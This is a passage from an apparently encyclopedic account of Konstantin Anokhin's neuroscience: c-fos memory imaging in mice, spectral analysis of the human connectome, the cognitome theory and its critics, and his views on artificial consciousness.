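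Four mice that learned to associate a sound with a shock had many green neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala and cortex, while four that stayed in their cages had almost none. In other mice, which had only explored a new box, all the green cells that the researchers identified were excitatory neurons. A second stain, for ordinary Fos, let them compare the cells labelled after two experiences three days apart in the same brain. The method clearly works, but a comparison with caged mice can't separate learning from its side effects. The mice came from lines bred in the United States, where Guenthner and colleagues had introduced this kind of permanent labelling. The group adapted their method and added the comparison of two experiences.

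In *Imaging of C-fos Activity in Neurons of the Mouse Parietal Association Cortex* (2021), Ivashkina, Gruzdeva and colleagues used a better control group, mice that heard the same sounds but got no shock. They studied the parietal association cortex, an area near the top of the brain, because researchers knew little about its role in memory. They first stained brain slices. The two groups of mice had similar numbers of Fos cells after training, but after a later memory test, the mice that had learned to associate the sound with the shock had more.

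They then used a microscope to follow 9,325 neurons in 16 living mice. Only 17% of these neurons changed their c-fos activity at any point. This time the difference appeared at training, when an average of 64 previously inactive neurons switched on in mice that got the shock, compared with 40 in those that only heard the sound. At the memory test the figures were 64 and 49, and the difference was not statistically significant.

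The two methods gave nearly opposite results about when learning matters in this region. Ivashkina and colleagues point out that staining counts all active cells, while the live count covers only cells that had been inactive before. That may explain the difference, but chance could also have contributed, since each of these groups had six or seven mice. In a third test, the group recorded the firing of 28 neurons that had been active in training. Most stayed silent, and none responded reliably to the sound the mice had learned to fear. The microscope reached only the upper layers of the cortex, and the group suggests the relevant cells may lie deeper.

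Anokhin has worked with physicists on imaging deep parts of the brain. He and Alexei Zheltikov, a laser physicist at Moscow State University, wrote a 2015 review with colleagues on optical methods for studying and controlling the brain. It appeared in *Uspekhi Fizicheskikh Nauk*, which lists 47 citations for it. A 2020 paper by Pochechuev and colleagues, including Anokhin, describes bundles of optical fibre that stay implanted in a mouse's brain and can be reconnected to the equipment. They carry images from several deep sites while the animal moves freely. In 2022 Anokhin, Zheltikov, Ivashkina and Toropova reported on neurons in another part of the cortex as mice recognised objects and places. Ivashkina and Toropova also continued the work on fear with him, including a mouse model of post-traumatic stress disorder.

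### Brain and Information

At Moscow State University, Anokhin's research became part of a larger project, *Brain and Information: From Natural to Artificial Intelligence*. The university's rector, the mathematician Viktor Sadovnichiy, directed the project, which ran for two and a half years. The university's partners were the Institute of Higher Nervous Activity and Neurophysiology and the Marchuk Institute of Numerical Mathematics, both part of the Academy of Sciences.

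The project's central idea was "cognitive information", which Anokhin defined in 2020 as the way a system's elements encode the whole system's interactions with its environment. For example, each place cell in the hippocampus fires when an animal is in a particular spot. The animal's position is a fact about the whole animal and its surroundings, but single cells encode it. If researchers can work out the position from the cells alone, they have found cognitive information in this sense. The project's researchers hoped that the principles would also apply to artificial systems.

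Math-Net.Ru lists eight papers that Anokhin co-wrote in 2021 and 2022 in the journal *Intelligent Systems. Theory and Applications*. One tracks how maps of place cells form in mice in a new environment. Another, with Gorsky and Nechaev, extracts a few shared variables from the activity of many place cells, and a third examines how the novelty and value of objects affect what hippocampal cells encode. The papers are only three to six pages long, and several deal with fear or memory tests rather than neural coding. They show active research in mice, but establishing a general principle that engineers could use would take much more.

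The university also set up a teaching and research school called *Brain, Cognitive Systems, Artificial Intelligence*. Anokhin heads it with Igor Sokolov, dean of the university's Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics. According to the faculty's 2021 account, the school offers master's programmes and trains students from their first years. Its flagship project is on how the brain encodes cognitive information. Anokhin called the school an experimental site for developing a new language in which people with completely different training could describe how cells create a mind. Kovalchuk had much the same aim, but the university could start with students who had not yet specialised.

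Anokhin has also taken part in the dialogues between Russian scientists and the Dalai Lama, which began in New Delhi in 2017 with a meeting on the nature of consciousness. His own subjects have stayed close to memory, and in October 2024 he gave a plenary talk in Russia on *Memory self-degradation in Alzheimer's disease*.

### The human connectome as a vibrating network

His best-known work with physicists concerns the connectome, the full map of physical connections between the neurons or regions of a brain. In *Spectral peculiarity and criticality of the human connectome* (2018, published in a journal in 2019), Anokhin, Avetisov, Gorsky, Nechaev, Nikita Pospelov and Olga Valba asked whether the human connectome is organised differently from those of other animals.

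They started by writing each map as a matrix, a square table with one row and one column for every node. An entry is 1 if two nodes are connected and 0 if they are not. Such a matrix has a set of numbers called eigenvalues, as many as there are nodes, which together describe the network as a whole. The eigenvalues of a closely related matrix, the Laplacian, correspond to the frequencies at which the network would vibrate if every connection were a spring.

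The researchers then shuffled the connections at random, keeping the number of connections at each node the same. If the shuffled network has nearly the same eigenvalues as the real one, the number of connections per node explains most of the structure. They measured the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.72 for the nematode worm and 0.83 for the macaque, but 1.45 and 1.53 for two sets of human data.

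Next they tried to restore what the shuffling had destroyed. Triangles, in which three nodes are all connected to each other, are a sign of local clustering. For the worm and the macaque, restoring the total number of triangles was enough for a good match. For the human network, they had to restore the number of triangles at each node.

The comparison is less direct than it looks. A node in the worm's map is a single neuron, while a node in the human map is a brain region containing a vast number of neurons. The human maps come from brain scans, and the macaque map comes from a database of earlier anatomical studies. The researchers checked that network size did not produce the difference, and found the same difference in human data processed by other methods. But they had only one macaque map and acknowledged that they could not check it in the same way. Scanning macaques and humans with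 the same method would be a much better test of whether the human brain is special.

The paper also claims that the human connectome is "critical", meaning that it sits at the boundary between two kinds of behaviour. The evidence comes from the gaps, *s*, between neighbouring eigenvalues of the Laplacian. If vibrations spread through the whole network, they affect one another and their frequencies stay apart. Very small gaps are then rare, and the probability of a gap is roughly proportional to *s*·exp(−*s*²/σ²). If each vibration stays in one part of the network, the frequencies are independent and small gaps are common, with a probability proportional to exp(−*s*/δ). Here σ and δ are constants. The human maps followed the first pattern for small gaps and the second for large ones. Physicists see the same mixture in materials on the border between conducting and insulating electricity.

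Anokhin and colleagues ran this test only on human maps and an artificial network, so it can't show that criticality is unique to humans. The test also concerns how neurons are wired rather than how they fire, although this kind of wiring could support critical activity.

Four of the six authors returned to the question without Anokhin, whom they thank for discussions. In *Metric structural human connectomes*, Bobyleva, Gorsky and colleagues (2024) used a database of 426 people to study individual vibrations. For each vibration, they summed the fourth powers of its strength at every node. With the total strength suitably fixed, the sum is 1 if the vibration is confined to one node and 1/*N* if it spreads evenly over *N* nodes. They confirmed that confined and widespread vibrations coexist, but did not find the sharp boundary between them the earlier paper had suggested. Many of the confined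 vibrations came from pairs of nodes with nearly the same neighbours.

Bobyleva and colleagues also built artificial connectomes using two rules. A new connection is more likely to go to a node that already has many, and its probability falls exponentially with distance, on a scale of about 3.5 millimetres. These rules reproduced much of the human pattern, including the local clustering, without fixing the number of triangles at each node. The clustering that had seemed to set humans apart may therefore largely reflect a constraint on long connections that all brains share. They now suggest, "with a lot of reservations", that the connectome operates in a broad near-critical range, which a living brain could maintain more easily than one exact point. But their networks had at most about a thousand nodes, and they concede that the signs of this range could be an effect of that small size.

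## The cognitome theory and its reception

Nobody could tell what an organism knows from its connectome, the map of connections between its neurons. In 2012 Anokhin introduced the word "cognitome" for a second network, formed on top of the network of neurons, that holds everything an organism has learned. He argues for this idea in *Cognitome* (2021), a long paper in the *Pavlov Journal of Higher Nervous Activity*.

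Anokhin thinks researchers need to explain the mind before they can fully understand consciousness. He treats the mind as a structure and consciousness as a process inside it, and he argues that nobody can fully understand a process without knowing the system it happens in. As an analogy, he told Scientific Russia that a town without streets has no traffic. Many researchers in this field take the opposite approach. They want to solve what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem, which is why physical processes in the brain come with any experience at all, and they hope the answer will also explain the mind.

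His second premise is that existing theories of consciousness don't describe this system. He rates four of them from zero to five on questions such as where and when experience arises in the brain, how it evolved, and who has it. All four score poorly on "who". One is the global neuronal workspace theory of the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, in which information becomes conscious when neurons with long fibres broadcast it across the brain. Dehaene explains that the brain's speech area then receives the information, so "you" can name what you see. Anokhin objects that the theory has described only neurons and introduces the "you" without explanation.

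This objection is partly about wording, since Dehaene could reply that "you" is short for the whole system that speaks, remembers and acts. It works better against the American neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, who held that conscious processes inform us about the state of our brains but cause nothing, because informing someone is already an effect.

Anokhin thinks researchers avoid the question because they fear the homunculus, the little man in the head who watches what the brain produces and would need a smaller man in his own. His third premise is that the "who" is real and is the cognitome, a higher level of brain organisation that needs its own concepts, just as biology needs concepts that chemistry lacks. He supports this with his grandfather's theory of functional systems. If an animal acts to reach a result it remembers, he argues, its experience determines its behaviour, and physiology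 alone does not. But neurons store that memory, so the argument shows that an explanation of behaviour must include goals and memories, but not that these form a level with causes of its own.

Anokhin concludes that consciousness is the large-scale integration of the cognitome's elements, but he doesn't defend this in detail. The paper ends with eight steps towards a theory, including solving the problem of mind before that of consciousness, and he leaves the full theory to a later publication. Earlier in the paper he says that a theory should first explain why experience has a felt quality, but the eight steps don't explain why integration in a hypernetwork should feel like anything.

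### How one memory leads to another

A COG, or "cognitive group", is a scattered set of neurons that together carry one element of experience, such as a person or a place. A neuron can belong to many COGs. The neurons that two or more COGs share form a LIG, or "linker of groups". COGs are the nodes of a neural hypernetwork, and LIGs are the links between them. Each node is itself a network of neurons.

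Suppose someone hears the word "violin". The sound activates some neurons of the violin COG. If the neurons in this COG have strengthened their connections with one another, as most theories of memory assume, the rest soon become active too. A few of them also belong to the COG for a grandmother who played the violin. They excite the other grandmother neurons, and she comes to mind. Her COG shares cells with the COG for her kitchen, so the kitchen may come to mind next. Because the linking cells are already part of both memories, the brain doesn't need a separate connection from a violin area to a grandmother area.

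In his 2013 interview with *V mire nauki*, Anokhin said that one COG could in this way open up almost all of a person's past experience nearly at once. But people who hear "violin" do not remember everything, so something must stop the spread. Inhibitory neurons could do it, but the theory would still need a rule for which COGs become active. It would also have to specify what kind of integration produces consciousness, because in a generalised epileptic seizure vast numbers of neurons fire together and the person loses consciousness.

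Anokhin thinks babies are born with a small cognitome that already includes warmth, milk and their mother's voice. It grows throughout life, although the brain adds almost no neurons. He says two brains could have the same weight and the same number of cells and connections but very different hypernetworks. This is true, but it doesn't show that the hypernetwork is anything more than the neurons and their connections. Two brains with the same number of connections can have them in different places and with different strengths, and that alone could give them different memories.

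### Causal power and integrated information

Anokhin argues that the cognitome is the brain's true nature, not just a useful way to describe it. He bases this on what he calls the principle of maximum existence, which holds that an object's essence lies in its greatest power to affect the world and be affected by it. He traces the idea to Plato's *Sophist*. A brain uses oxygen and gives off heat, as other organs do, but it has far larger effects through what its owner knows and wants, so on this principle it is essentially a mind.

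Anokhin compares COGs to proteins, which have properties that their amino acids lack. The comparison is good, but it also points to a weakness. Biochemists explain what a protein does by the order of its amino acids, how the chain folds and the molecules around it. If COGs are like proteins, researchers should be able to explain them in terms of neurons, but Anokhin says the cognitive level is irreducible. The principle also sets no upper limit on the levels. People have some of their largest effects on the world as members of companies and armies, so one could argue that the highest level is outside the brain.

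The integrated information theory of Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also ties consciousness to causal power. Tononi starts from five properties that he thinks every experience has, such as being unified and having definite limits, and asks what a physical system must be like to have them. He concludes that its parts must affect one another in a way that can't be broken down into independent pieces, and he uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how far a system meets this condition. The theory could explain why damage to the cerebellum, which has several times as many neurons as the cortex, disturbs movement but hardly affects consciousness. Its neurons work in separate modules, so they integrate little information.

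In 2013 Anokhin called integrated information theory the only truly mathematical theory of consciousness, but pointed out that it is impractical. Calculating Φ for the 302 neurons of a nematode worm would require a computer to consider every way of dividing the network, which he said would take about 10⁷⁹ years.

By 2021 Anokhin was more critical of Tononi's theory. It allows consciousness in a photodiode or a simple grid of physical elements, and Anokhin objects that this is no longer what other people mean by the word. Tononi measures a system's causal power over itself, so a completely passive system with no contact with the world could be conscious, while Anokhin is interested in what an organism can do in its surroundings and what it has learned there. Tononi does not require learning or memory, although his colleagues found that simulated creatures developed more integrated information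 when they evolved in more complex environments.

Anokhin's version fits ordinary ideas about minds better, but Tononi's is more precise because it at least defines what to measure. Anokhin has no corresponding formula for the causal power of a COG, so his claim that the cognitive level has the most causal power remains an assumption. If COGs are scattered throughout the brain, he also needs his own explanation of why losing so many neurons in the cerebellum matters so little to consciousness.

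### How many COGs fit into a lifetime

In the 2013 interview, Anokhin estimated how many elements a cognitome could hold. A human brain has more possible patterns of activity than there are particles in the known universe, so he instead counted the moments of consciousness in a lifetime. Seventy years is about 2.2 billion seconds, and people sleep for about a third of that, which leaves just under 1.5 billion waking seconds. He takes a moment of consciousness to last a fraction of a second, so a person has several billion of them.

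Most of these moments leave no lasting memory, and the brain groups the rest into meaningful episodes. Anokhin concludes that a lifetime of memory holds well under a billion elements, and perhaps no more than the number of books in the British Library. The library has about 14 million books, which would mean one lasting element for every 105 seconds awake. For a mouse that lives three years, or about 90 million seconds, he suggests at most a million elements. That is one for every 90 seconds of life, or one for about every 45 seconds awake if the mouse sleeps half the time.

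Only the lifespans and sleeping times are straightforward measurements. The length of a conscious moment has some experimental support but depends on how researchers define it. The final step from billions of moments to millions of memories is a guess, because Anokhin gives no measured rate at which moments become lasting memories. He also assumes that one moment adds at most one COG, although someone who meets a stranger in an unfamiliar town might form several at once. The estimate shows only that the number of COGs need not be astronomical.

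### Finding and counting a COG

Anokhin proposes to identify COGs with c-fos. Cells that express it in two different experiences would be candidates for a LIG. But c-fos staining can't show which labeled cells belong to which COG. A mouse that gets a shock in a new box may form separate COGs for the box, the sound and the pain, and all their cells would look the same.

Without a measured size for COGs, researchers also can't tell how many shared neurons make a LIG. Suppose each COG in a mouse's brain has a million neurons, roughly the size Anokhin gives for a functional system. If membership were random, any two COGs would share about 14,000 of the brain's 70 million neurons, whether or not the mouse had ever connected the two experiences. The overlap would have to be far larger than this to indicate that two memories were related. With COGs of 10,000 neurons, the chance overlap would be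 only one or two neurons.

Switching off the shared cells is a better test. In 2017 Jun Yokose, Kaoru Inokuchi and colleagues in Japan taught mice to avoid a taste and, separately, to fear a sound. After the mice had repeatedly recalled both memories together, they began to freeze in response to the taste. When the researchers then silenced the cells in the amygdala that the two memories shared, the connection weakened but each memory remained intact, as expected if those cells formed a LIG.

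The result is good evidence that shared neurons link memories, but it doesn't favour the cognitome over older theories. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that groups of neurons that fire together carry thoughts, and a neuron can belong to more than one such group. Anokhin adds the claim that these groups have causal powers of their own. One test would be whether a map of COGs predicts an animal's next action better than an equally detailed map of its neurons. In 2013 Anokhin said that the theory's axioms and predictions still had to be worked out.

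In April 2018 he presented a more specific idea in a talk called *Cognitome: Neural Hypernetworks and Percolation Hypothesis of Consciousness*. Percolation is the point at which small clusters in a growing network suddenly join into one that spans most of it. If consciousness depends on such a threshold, it should appear abruptly as more COGs become linked, for example when a patient wakes from anaesthesia. Dehaene's theory also predicts a sudden change, which he calls "ignition", so an experiment to distinguish the two theories would have to measure the links between COGs as well as how quickly consciousness returns.

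### Counting holes from inside a mouse's head

Anokhin and a group of mathematicians have tried to extract one part of the cognitome from recordings of real neurons. For *Topology of cognitive maps* (2022), Sorokin, Ayzenberg and colleagues put four mice into arenas with one, two or three obstacles for 10 to 12 minutes each. Miniature microscopes on the animals' heads recorded activity in the hippocampus, usually from about 500 neurons per mouse. The researchers tested whether they could work out the number of obstacles from this activity alone.

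They used two methods. The first relies on place cells and the patches of the arena where they fire. The researchers draw a point for every cell, connect two points if the cells fire together, and fill in a triangle if three do. A theorem by the Soviet mathematician Pavel Alexandrov guarantees that the resulting shape has as many holes as the arena if the patches cover the floor and every patch and overlap is a single piece without holes. Some real place cells don't meet these conditions, and nobody can tell which ones from brain activity alone.

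The second method represents the activity of all the chosen neurons at one moment as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As a mouse runs around an obstacle, these points should form a loop. The researchers used a program called Isomap to flatten the space while keeping neighbouring points close together, and then looked for loops.

Both methods found loops that matched the mouse's path, most clearly the large one along the outer wall. But they didn't reliably give the right number of obstacles. When the researchers used other neurons instead of place cells, they found far more loops, so the place cells seem to carry information about the arena's shape. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no procedure that works on every such recording, and that 500 neurons may be too few.

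They also checked in the other direction. They looked at all the recorded neurons and picked out the five to ten that were active during short periods when a mouse was circling an obstacle. About 70% of these were cells they had already selected as place cells. They consider this very significant, but they had selected about half of all the neurons, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 50%.

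The study provides little evidence for or against the cognitome theory. Neuroscientists have known about place cells since the 1970s, and other theories of the hippocampus also predict that these cells reflect the layout of an arena. The groups of neurons that encoded loops at the beginning of a session were almost unrelated to those that encoded them at the end, which could be a problem for Anokhin. A COG is supposed to be a lasting unit of experience, so he would have to explain whether the same COG had replaced its members within ten minutes or the mouse had formed a new one.

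### Philosophers, a linguist and a joint book

The most direct published criticism comes from the philosophers Kanaev and Dryaeva in *Evolutionary path of consciousness and reason* (2023). They agree with Konstantin Anokhin that conscious activity is more than the sum of simpler systems, but they object to the central role he gives "anticipatory reflection" in how cognitive systems are organised. The term is Pyotr Anokhin's and refers to an organism's model of events that have not happened yet. Kanaev and Dryaeva argue that this ability is itself a product of evolution and so can't be the main principle that formed such systems.

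They suggest that the activity of different parts of the nervous system began to interfere, as overlapping waves do. The resulting pattern made the organism more efficient, existed for it as a subjective state, and prepared the way for knowledge of the world. The objection is fair because Anokhin faults other theories for neglecting evolution, yet his own eight steps do not supply an evolutionary history. The alternative has the same gap as his theory, though, because it doesn't explain why an interference pattern should feel like anything. Anokhin does not appear to have answered them in print.

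Tatiana Chernigovskaya, a neurolinguist at St Petersburg University, has adopted Anokhin's vocabulary but doubts his methods. In *Neuroscience in Search of Meanings* (2021) she describes human hypernetworks and cognitomes as the peak of biological evolution. She asks how such models relate to language, attention or metaphor, and argues that scientists can't understand the human brain by scaling up data from other species. She writes that human neurons may be much like those of animals, but the networks they form differ in kind. She recommends studying art as evidence of what the brain can do.

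Anokhin did most of his experiments on chicks and mice, so if she is right, they can't reveal much about the human mind. But the two kinds of research answer different questions. Experiments on mice can test whether shared neurons link two memories, which studying a Caravaggio painting can't do, though they can't show how people understand metaphors.

Chernigovskaya and Anokhin have since published a book, *The Brain and Its Self* (2026), which combines a short history of brain research, conversations recorded in the Altai mountains, and earlier talks and articles. In the conversations, they list 20 questions that a theory of the brain should answer and end up equating brain and mind. Svetlana Yastrebova reviewed the book that August in *What is my mind?* (2026), for the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*. She recommends it to specialists and other thoughtful readers but warns that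 it is not always easy.

Yastrebova notes that nobody manages to define "mind" unambiguously, and that some take it to mean reason and others consciousness, the psyche or even the brain itself. The theory's equation of mind and brain is trivial if "mind" already means the brain, and it conflicts with Anokhin's own distinction between mind and consciousness if "mind" means conscious experience.

### Artificial minds

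In 2013 Anokhin said that a theory of consciousness should apply to different physical carriers, including artificial ones. He reasoned that animals with very different brains can do similar cognitive tasks, so a theory written in terms of one species' anatomy would be too narrow. He also thought engineers could learn from the cognitome, particularly from the way one COG calls up others.

Anokhin told Scientific Russia in 2021 that a brain kept alive in a flask from the start would not develop an intellect, because it could not act, feel needs or explore the world. He made an exception for Professor Dowell, whose severed head goes on thinking in a Soviet science fiction novel, because Dowell had already built up a cognitome during his life. Anokhin expected AI to benefit from knowledge of how brains learn and encode information, and eventually of how they think and become conscious. He also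 warned of profound ethical problems.

St Petersburg University's *Member of the Russian Academy of Sciences assesses possibility to model artificial consciousness* (2024) reports that Anokhin spoke to the news agency RIA Novosti in October 2024, after a talk at a Moscow conference on AI and consciousness. He said that artificial consciousness is achievable through an algorithm of "cognitive accretion", but that nobody should build it because its behaviour would be unpredictable. He said he would prefer AI systems that have cognitive abilities but are not conscious.

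Anokhin said that only systems with a cognitome can be conscious. He gave three requirements for animals: a deep nervous system, functional systems that can produce new behaviour, and long-term memory. He did not say whether a chatbot could meet equivalent requirements, but he retold British AI researcher Murray Shanahan's account of a conversation in which the chatbot Claude said it had a personality and could think. He blamed the disagreement among experts on a poor understanding of both language models and human consciousness, and said that a theory should start with consciousness in nature.

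His group has also used artificial networks to develop methods for studying brains. In a 2025 paper, *Fast gradient-free activation maximization for neurons in spiking neural networks*, Nikita Pospelov, Anokhin and colleagues studied a network whose units send brief pulses, as neurons do. An algorithm showed the network computer-generated images, measured how strongly a chosen unit responded, and used the responses to choose the next images until it found those that excited the unit most. The algorithm doesn't need the network's internal equations, only the responses, so researchers could in principle use it on living neurons. Some units became highly selective early in training, while others, especially in deeper layers, changed what they responded to as the network learned. The method could help identify what a single neuron in a COG responds to, but finding the whole group would still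 require recording from many neurons at once.
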